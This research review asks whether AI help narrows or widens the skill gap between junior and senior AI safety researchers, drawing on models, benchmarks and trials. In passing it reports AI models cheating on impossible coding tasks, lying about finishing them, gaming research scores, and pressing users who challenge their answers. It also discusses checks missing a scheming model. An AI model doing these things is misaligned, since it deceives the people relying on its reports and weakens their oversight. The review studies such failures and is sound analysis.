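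Gan and Gan, one of whom works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, show with a model that even a good AI checker can leave people badly prepared. An organisation in the model pays for its staff to practise as long as the errors they catch justify the cost. A better AI checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table compares two organisations from their numerical example.

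| | With the weakest AI checker | With the best AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice. This is reasonable, because a better checker lowers the combined cost of errors and practice on average, which may be good enough for most businesses. In safety research, however, the worst harm could come in the rare cases where the checker fails, and relying on AI to check AI assumes that average performance is what matters.

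The percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from any real organisation. The model also optimistically assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed and starts retraining at once. After ten periods, the difference in detection has shrunk to six points. Safety researchers would get no such warning if a checker silently missed one kind of deception. Gan and Gan also point out that people don't have to keep doing every task by hand to stay able to check it. Simulations or exercises may work as well, if somebody tests whether they do.

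A more hopeful reply is that people will use the time AI saves to build other skills. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, so they presumably got practice at planning. AI may even let them practice more often. One Anthropic engineer described a cycle of building, meeting and revising that shrank from a couple of weeks to a couple of hours. A junior researcher who sees how ten projects turn out in a year, instead of two, might develop research taste sooner.

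This assumes that people spend the saved time on learning. Anthropic's staff reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more, which suggests much of the benefit went into extra output. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Some of that work was exploratory and probably taught them something, but some was documentation and small conveniences.

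It also assumes that people can learn to judge experiments without having run many themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users may never develop the foundational skills they need to become experts or to take over when the automation fails. Balepur and colleagues' results partly fit this, since students who already knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better. Today's senior researchers can't settle the question from their own experience, because they learned to judge experiments while also running them.

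## Whether AI can supply judgement as well as execution

If AI could judge experiments as well as senior researchers do, it would matter much less whether newcomers learn to judge them. But if AI can only carry experiments out, senior researchers' judgement may become more important as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) formalises this in an economic model, which also explains how the same technology can narrow a gap at first and widen it later.

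### Two skills and one AI

In Benzell and Myers's model, a job consists of several tasks. Each worker has a level of skill at each task, and so does the AI. Workers hand a task to the AI if it is better at it than they are, and otherwise do it themselves. In the simplest version there are two equally important tasks. For research, these could be execution and judgement:

Y = √(execution × judgement)

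Because the formula multiplies the two skills, improving one helps a person more if they are already strong in the other. A hundred extra experiments would do little for someone who can't tell which ones are worth running.

Suppose a senior researcher has an execution skill of 4 and a judgement skill of 8, while a junior has 1 and 2. The table shows what they produce as the AI gets better at execution but doesn't help with judgement.

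| AI's execution skill | Senior's output | Junior's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Nobody uses the AI until its skill passes 1. Between 1 and 4, only the junior gains from it, so the gap shrinks both as a ratio and as a difference. Beyond 4, both hand execution to the same AI, so they differ only in judgement. The senior has four times the junior's judgement, and the square root of four is two, so the ratio stays at 2 however good the AI becomes. But the difference grows, because each improvement in execution adds twice as much to the senior's output, and it returns to its original size when the AI's skill reaches 9.

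Now suppose the AI's judgement also improves, with its execution at 16. When its judgement reaches 4, the junior relies on it but the senior doesn't, so the junior's output is 8 and the senior's is 11.31. When it reaches 8, the gap closes. AI judgement therefore starts to narrow the gap as soon as it is better than a junior's, long before it matches a senior's. Benzell and Myers caution that full equality appears in the model only because the model contains no other tasks. Real people would still differ in whatever AI couldn't do.

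Benzell and Myers list ten experiments with generative AI. It narrowed the gaps between workers in seven and widened them in three. They suspect that narrowing has been more common because the AI was better than the weakest workers but not the strongest, as in the second row of the table. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report that in many of the cases they study, the gap shrinks and then grows as the technology improves. AI has probably already passed this turning point in coding, since even senior staff at AI companies now write little code by hand. If so, and if AI still can't help with judgement, the gap between what juniors and seniors produce should now be growing.

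### When the skills don't go together

The example makes the senior better at both tasks. But some research leads have hardly coded for years, and some newcomers arrive from software companies. Suppose such a lead has an execution skill of 2 and a judgement of 9, while the newcomer has 8 and 1. Without AI, they produce 4.24 and 2.83. An AI with an execution skill of 4 raises the lead's output to 6 and leaves the newcomer's unchanged, so the gap widens from the start. With an AI whose execution skill is 16, they produce 12 and 4.

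AI can also reverse the ranking if the less productive person has the better judgement. A psychologist with an execution skill of 1 and a judgement of 8 produces 2.83, while an engineer with 9 and 2 produces 4.24. Once the AI's execution reaches 9, the psychologist produces 8.49 and the engineer still produces 4.24. An experiment that recorded only the size of the gap would show that it had widened, but not that the order had reversed.

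It isn't obvious which pattern fits safety research. In the general population, intellectual skills tend to be positively correlated. Among 1,618 American workers, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Inside a single organisation, the correlation can be negative, because if a laboratory hires only people above an overall standard, anyone it hires despite weak coding must be unusually good at something else. An experiment on one laboratory's staff might therefore show that AI widens gaps, while an experiment on all applicants to the field shows that it narrows them.

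### What the model takes for granted

Benzell and Myers assume that workers know when the AI is better than they are, which seems their least realistic assumption for research. Suppose the AI has an execution skill of 16 but a judgement of only 1, and the junior in the first example mistakenly lets it make the decisions too. The junior's output falls from 5.66 to 4. The senior doesn't make this mistake and still produces 11.31, so the ratio of senior to junior output rises from 2 to 2.8. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that some people in experiments, including the weaker business owners in Kenya, have done worse with AI than without it, which shouldn't happen if everyone delegates wisely.

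Their model also leaves out differences in how well people use AI. If seniors are better at giving an agent precise instructions, they will get better execution than juniors from the same tool. The model also assumes that the tasks and the effort spent on each stay fixed. In practice, researchers who no longer have to code can spend more time deciding what to do, though it is unclear whether the extra time helps a junior as much as a senior.

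Kwa's formula for the rise in research output, U = M^β, describes differences in how people spend their time, not in their skill. M is the coding speedup, and β is the share of time a person spent coding before it. If, for illustration, a junior spent 80% of the time coding and a senior spent 20%, an eightfold speedup would raise the junior's output 5.3-fold and the senior's 1.5-fold.

If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the senior's increase would rise from 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold, and the junior's only from 5.3-fold to 5.6-fold. Help with judgement would benefit the senior more, whereas in Benzell and Myers's model it benefits the junior first. The results differ because AI multiplies what a person already does in Kwa's formula, but replaces the person's skill with its own in Benzell and Myers's model. Real help with judgement could work either way. If a chatbot lists five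 objections to an experiment, it may save a senior an hour by listing four they were about to think of, while a junior might never have thought of any of the five.

The 8-fold figure may be too high. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusions. One colleague objects that AI writes longer code for the same purpose and that much of it is barely useful, and thinks the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5-fold. With the same illustrative shares of time, the junior's output would then rise 2.1-fold and the senior's 1.2-fold.

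### Choosing between research proposals

Both models leave open how good AI's judgement is. The most direct test in safety research is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal out of five, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

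The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other models scored between 41% and 59%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label.

Each AI model's score has a confidence interval of roughly ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 might therefore be no better than chance or close to 70%, and the ranking of the models means very little. The researchers' figure is also uncertain, ranging from 70% to 82% when Baig and colleagues use other ways of choosing which pairs to keep. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

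Models with greater general ability don't seem to do much better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest agents at the time, scored 51% and 48%, while Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%. The benchmark is too small to show that the newer models are worse, but a large improvement would have been visible. The newest models tested date from July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

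AI models tended to favour the proposal that answered the research question more directly, although they were instructed to judge the ideas themselves, and this caused some of Fable 5's errors. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs.

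The 69% is not far below the 76% that researchers managed on different-question pairs, and with so few pairs the two are statistically indistinguishable. To reliably tell a true 69% from a true 76%, a study would need about 600 independent pairs for each. But 69% is the better of Fable 5's two results. When it couldn't see the questions, its accuracy on the same 74 pairs was 61%.

AI models may also make useful judgements that barely affect their choices. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences, at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices. Better instructions might get them to give novelty more weight. Showing the models researchers' past scores and comments raised Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations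 suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a reviewer liked.

### How far experts agree

The researchers' 77% applies to pairs on which somebody had a clear and confident preference. Before discussion, and with all levels of confidence included, two researchers comparing the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Overall agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements made with strong confidence after discussion.

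Baig and colleagues had an AI classify the researchers' disagreements using recordings of their discussions. In 23% of cases, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Misreadings are easy to fix, but the first two kinds of disagreement are about research judgement.

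A single AI system wrote all the proposals, so many of them may have been about equally good, which could explain the low agreement. Research taste may also be less of a shared skill than people in the field believe. If experienced researchers disagree about most ordinary proposals, there is no single expert opinion for an AI to learn, and a newcomer who disagrees with one senior researcher may well agree with another.

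The least experienced people in the study had already spent six months in the field, so it doesn't show how newcomers would score on TASTE. For the expertise gap, that is the most useful missing number. An AI model that agrees with the labels 69% of the time could help newcomers choose if they agreed only 55% of the time, but following its advice would make their choices worse if they agreed 72% of the time.

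An AI model can also agree with experts and still be wrong. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. Opinions about a proposal therefore don't reliably predict the result, and an AI model that disagrees with a TASTE label may sometimes have the better judgement.

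Baig and colleagues encountered this difficulty on a small scale. In December 2025 they generated 40 proposals with AI and entered their two favourites in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The selectors didn't notice that an AI had written two of the proposals, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. With human help in choosing, AI can evidently produce a proposal that is middling by the standards of full-time researchers, but Baig and colleagues couldn't reliably tell it from a much weaker one.

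### Judgement in the middle of a project

A project also needs judgement after somebody has chosen it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and people who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

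Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

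Both graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed course again, although more than 100 hours remained. It then argued that no method of this kind could work. One grader called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

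An AI reviewer that saw only the drafts never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. So AI could apparently recognise some of the problems but didn't act on them properly. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious even about whether it recognised them, since both papers were bad and the reviewer might reject everything.

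Two papers are very little evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. But they published the reviews and logs, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. That agent found a dataset with real changes in it, but spent its whole budget in about two days. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

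*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used many more papers but a less direct measure. It tested whether an agent would make the same decisions as the researchers behind 152 papers that another leading conference had chosen for talks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's best idea for each paper scored 0.29 for similarity to the real one. Its experimental plans scored 0.36 and its write-ups 0.65. The agent often identified the same general problem as the researchers but rarely the same method.

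The order fits the view that AI is weaker at deciding what to do than at carrying it out. But a different idea isn't necessarily a worse one, and the agent had far more information when it wrote up known findings than when it had to come up with an idea. The main tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that Si and colleagues chose because it couldn't have seen the papers. A current model would probably score higher.

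### Why expert directions made no difference elsewhere

In Anthropic's August study, agents reduced alignment failures just as well without a starting idea from an experienced researcher. This seems to conflict with the two rejected papers. Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain the difference, but the scoring probably can. In the August study, Chen and colleagues scored each attempt after about half an hour of training, so an agent that started in a bad direction found out quickly and moved on, and good initial advice saved it little time.

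Experts' advice on such problems may not be very good in any case. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues found that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The agents in the two-paper study had good directions but no score to correct them. They went wrong when deciding whether a weak result on a small dataset was a reason to abandon an idea. A senior researcher's opening suggestion might not have helped them much, but a senior who looked at the first results and told them to try again on real data probably would have. The two findings are compatible if judgement matters more for interpreting results than for choosing where to start. On a gradable problem, whoever built the benchmark has already done most of the interpretation.

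The two studies also set different standards. In one the agents had to improve a score, and in the other they had to write a paper that a leading conference would accept, which most human submissions fail to do. This may explain some of the contrast, but it doesn't explain why the agents stopped exploring after a few hours, which would be a mistake by either standard.

People who run agents on gradable problems describe a similar division of labour. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that improve large recommendation systems, reports that engineers no longer implement and test each hypothesis. They set the objective, adjust the measure of success, diagnose failures and decide what to release. According to the paper, this requires more expertise than before. This is the impression of people who build such agents, and it comes from one kind of work, but it fits the first example, in which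 the senior's judgement becomes more valuable as execution improves.

AI companies could try to train models to have better judgement, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers on TASTE. But it is hard to find something reliable to train them on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents will have to learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, even though their arguments may be too complex for people to evaluate. It adds that copies of an AI share weights and training data, so asking ten copies for their opinions could be much less useful than asking ten researchers.

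An experiment that varied the judgement and kept the execution the same could test whether AI can supply both. Agents could work on 30 open-ended safety questions that researchers had answered but not yet published. Each agent would stop for a decision at fixed points, such as after the first results and before the write-up. For each question, one agent would get decisions from a senior researcher, one from a newcomer and one from another AI model, while a fourth would decide for itself. Graders who didn't know who had made the decisions would assess the papers, and others would try to replicate the main findings. If each project had the budget that Kirgis and colleagues used, the 120 projects would cost about $360,000 in calls to AI models, plus computing power and the experts' time.

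If the agents did best with a senior and no better with the AI adviser than with a newcomer, AI would mainly be supplying execution, and further progress in execution would widen the gap between juniors and seniors. If the AI adviser did as well as the senior, newcomers could use it too, provided they knew when to trust its judgement over their own. If agents deciding for themselves did as well as those with a senior's help, the expertise gap would hardly matter for questions of this kind.

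## Whether researchers notice when AI help makes the work worse

When AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, who gains from it depends a lot on who avoids overreliance.

In an invented example, a junior researcher working alone gets 40% of a set of questions right and a senior gets 70%. With AI, both look at its answer first. If they notice a mistake, they work out the answer themselves, and otherwise they accept what the AI gave them. The junior notices one mistake in five and the senior four in five, and neither ever rejects a correct answer. Their accuracy is then

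p + (1 − p) × d × s

where p is how often the AI is right, d is the share of its mistakes that the person notices, and s is the person's accuracy alone.

| | Junior | Senior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| AI right 90% of the time | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| AI right 60% of the time | 63% | 82% | 19 points |
| AI right 25% of the time | 31% | 67% | 36 points |

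With the same two people and the same habits, the gap in accuracy narrows when the AI is good and widens when it is bad. Somebody who notices every mistake can't lose accuracy by using AI, while somebody who notices none ends up exactly as accurate as the AI. If the senior noticed only one mistake in five, like the junior, the AI in the last row would cut the senior's accuracy from 70% to about 36%, and the gap would almost disappear only because both did badly.

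### Good and bad tasks for the same AI

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested a task that suited the AI and one that didn't. The title refers to the idea that AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder. In spring 2023, 758 BCG consultants took part, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. After each consultant did a practice task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to do a similar task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts.

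About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, which involved 18 small tasks such as drafting a press release. Graders gave consultants with GPT-4 scores 38% higher than the control group's, or 42.5% higher if they had also had the training. AI users also completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

Consultants who had done worse than average on the practice task improved by 43% with AI, and those who had done better improved by 17%. These figures, which economists often cite as evidence that AI narrows gaps, compare AI users' scores with their own practice scores, not with the control group's scores. Some of the people who scored badly on the practice task were unlucky and would have done better the second time without AI. The 43% is therefore probably too high an estimate of AI's effect on the weaker half, and the 17% may be too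 low for the stronger half.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in some interview notes pointed to a different answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had revised the case several times until GPT-4 got it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, about 70% did, and with GPT-4 and the training, only about 60%. The two AI groups together were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without AI.

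Since the case was built to mislead GPT-4, the 19-point difference doesn't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary work. It does show that many capable people will accept a wrong answer they could have avoided. BCG describes all 758 consultants as junior, so we don't know whether a partner at the firm would have caught the mistake.

The training seems to have made results worse, though the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. On the shoe task, trained consultants copied more of GPT-4's text, and people who copied more got better grades. Copying more would have hurt them on the brand task. A course that teaches new safety researchers to get more out of AI could also make their work worse if it doesn't teach them when to stop relying on it.

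AI also made wrong answers look better. Graders rated the written recommendations of AI users 18% to 25% higher, and the improvement held even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand. A mentor reading a junior's AI-assisted report may face the same problem, because AI can remove the clumsy writing that used to hint at weak thinking.

Asking the AI whether it is sure may not help much. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while solving a problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers. Walsh recommends checking answers outside the chat. Current models may concede more readily, but a model that gives in to every objection is no better as a check, because a junior researcher's mistaken objection would make it abandon a correct answer.

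### Slower work that felt faster

People can catch most of an AI's bad output and still misjudge whether it helps them overall. The best-known example is METR's trial from early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

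Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

The programmers were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took. They also kept less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. But they didn't notice how much time prompting, waiting, reading and fixing took in total. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for speed.

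The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well, where they had the least to learn from an AI. Becker and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the trial was too small to compare kinds of task reliably. They warn that AI might well have sped up the same people on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools starting in August 2025, and ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true savings are probably larger because of the people and tasks missing from the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who dislike working without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks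 that had to be done without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

METR now thinks that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates an overall time saving of 6%. A rough adjustment for the programmers and tasks missing from the data, deliberately chosen to lean high, raises the estimate to 20%.

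TFD also found that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. So programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. This evidence is fairly weak, because TFD didn't estimate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference. It is hard to say whether programmers still overestimate AI's help in general, because the tasks missing from METR's data are the ones they are most enthusiastic about, and their enthusiasm may well be justified.

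A programmer may also fail to notice problems caused by AI help because a colleague has to deal with them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI. By May 2026 the developers were still getting more done individually, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. The review isn't entirely reliable, since it describes METR's estimate for the original programmers as essentially unchanged even though it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. But the pattern fits safety organisations' complaint that juniors accept tangled code that somebody else has to rewrite. Such a junior could honestly report a large speedup.

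### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate how much better off a researcher is. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value.

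One likely reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic seems to be working 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than what they could otherwise have done in those four hours, the value of the week's work hasn't changed. A safety researcher who builds an interactive display for every minor result could make the same mistake.

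METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favours this explanation. But they may also have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. If the first explanation is right, telling people that they tend to overestimate AI's benefits may reduce that bias.

METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could see what they had produced, it was confident that they had exaggerated. The survey is also open to selection bias, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

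Respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The programmers in METR's trial believed they were getting a similar benefit at about that time, but the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the survey answers could be right. Still, a survey of junior and senior safety researchers would be a poor way to measure the expertise gap. If juniors reported twice the benefit, AI might have helped them more, or they might only have been more optimistic about it.

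### Checking published research

Programmers usually notice when their code doesn't run, but a mistake in research can survive into the published paper without causing any visible problem, so somebody has to look for it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people find such mistakes. They randomly divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams of about three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the main results of a social science paper from the original data and code, find errors in the code, and propose two further tests of whether the conclusions held.

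Some teams worked without AI, others could use ChatGPT however they liked, and "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves. At each event, some of the papers contained errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. Major errors, such as a wrongly defined variable, could affect the paper's claims, while minor errors were easy to fix and left the claims intact.

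| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced about as many papers as teams without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the difference in minor errors could easily be chance. In later focus groups, people from the AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams had not been significantly faster. As in METR's trial, the help seems to have felt more useful than it was, though only 11 people from these teams joined the focus groups, and they already knew the main results.

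The experiment doesn't establish that overreliance caused the missed errors. AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors than those that sent fewer, the opposite of what a simple overreliance explanation would predict. However, none of these differences was significant at the usual threshold, and teams that sent more prompts may simply have worked harder. Perhaps writing prompts and reading replies took time away from reading the code. The advantage of working without AI was also concentrated in teams that used Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the experiment.

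The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current agents would almost certainly reproduce far more than 37% of the papers, because they have become best at running and repairing code, and they would probably find more errors too. The effect on the human teams is less clear. If an agent reports within ten minutes that it has reproduced a paper and found two errors, a team may be less inclined to spend the remaining six hours and fifty minutes looking for more.

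This is the most relevant of the experiments to safety research because trained researchers were checking real studies. A scoring program that misreads long replies would count as a major error under Brodeur and colleagues' definition. But the teams had the original code and knew there might be errors to find. Safety researchers often have to judge studies whose code is fine but whose conclusions may still not follow.

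### Errors that reviewers may not recognise

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI's mistakes in alignment research will be especially hard for reviewers to catch. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next AI system is safe. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, but worry that the agents could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

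The argument starts from the claim that researchers can't directly test whether a possibly dangerous system would cause a disaster, because they can't give it the chance to cause one. Instead they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. That judgement is hard to supervise because the people grading it may share the researchers' misconceptions.

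Other sciences have recovered from such misconceptions. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then a better theory showed otherwise. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

People make such errors too, so the argument also depends on AI's errors being harder to spot. One reason to expect this is that companies train AI partly on human approval, which removes the kinds of mistakes that reviewers reliably notice and leaves the kinds they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as writing a test for scheming and giving the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. As AI improves, some of its arguments may become too complicated for people to follow.

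Errors can arise even if every study is sound, and a reviewer who checks each paper separately would not find them. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a model is scheming, and each correctly states that its method would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and none of the methods works if it is false. The chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is then at least 10%.

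Copies of one AI model probably share more assumptions than members of a human team do. The copies can also produce many more studies, which leaves reviewers with more possible connections to trace and less time for each.

This argument is about future systems, and it includes no measurement of how often reviewers miss AI's errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task 29% of the time. A careful reviewer can detect both. Anthropic's researchers also caught automated researchers gaming their scores, though nobody can count the cases they missed.

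The point about combining studies follows from ordinary probability. It is less certain that reviewers will find AI's errors harder to spot than people's, but experiments could test that.

### How far expertise protects

Subject knowledge helps people deal with ordinary mistakes. The programmers in METR's trial threw away or rewrote most of the AI's code, and at IG the marketing specialists made better use of AI drafts than the technology specialists did. If safety research works the same way, senior researchers should catch more of an agent's bad code and badly designed tests than junior ones.

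But people who have the necessary skill can fail to use it, and in two experiments they did worse because they had AI. In the BCG experiment, 84.5% of consultants without AI solved the brand case, so most of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 could probably have solved it alone. Brodeur and colleagues assigned researchers to teams at random, so the AI-assisted teams were presumably as able to find major errors as the teams without AI, which found twice as many.

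Seniors also have more to lose from a wrong AI answer, because they are more likely to have got the question right on their own. In the example at the start of this section, on questions that the AI always gets wrong, the junior's accuracy falls by 32 points, from 40% to 8%. The senior has to notice more than about 54% of the AI's mistakes to lose less than that. A senior who is busy and trusts the AI could easily notice fewer.

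If Bowkis and colleagues are right about unfamiliar errors, seniors may not notice many more of them than juniors do. Experienced researchers know the mistakes people tend to make, such as mixing up training and test data, but this may not help them predict an agent's mistakes. Their knowledge of the subject would still help them recognize implausible results. None of these experiments gave juniors and seniors the same misleading AI output, so we can't say how large the seniors' advantage is.

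### Ways to make checking easier

A common reply is that nobody has to judge a whole safety assessment at once, because *scalable oversight* methods break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single point of dispute, and a person decides which of them is right about it. A newcomer who can't assess a 60-page report might still be able to tell whether a graph supports one sentence in it.

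Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful as long as the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but they see two problems. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a strong one. The second is that somebody has to combine the answers. Existing methods mostly treat this step as simple logic, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. Checking each of the ten studies on scheming more carefully wouldn't reveal that they share an assumption, unless one of the smaller questions is about that assumption.

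Another reply is to have AI check the work. A separate agent could rerun the analysis from the raw data without seeing the first agent's conclusions, which avoids arguing with a model that defends its own answer. This should work well for code and statistics. For harder judgements, a person still has to decide whether to believe the checker. In Shi and colleagues' study of AI oversight, people were much less accurate with AI help on the questions the AI got wrong.

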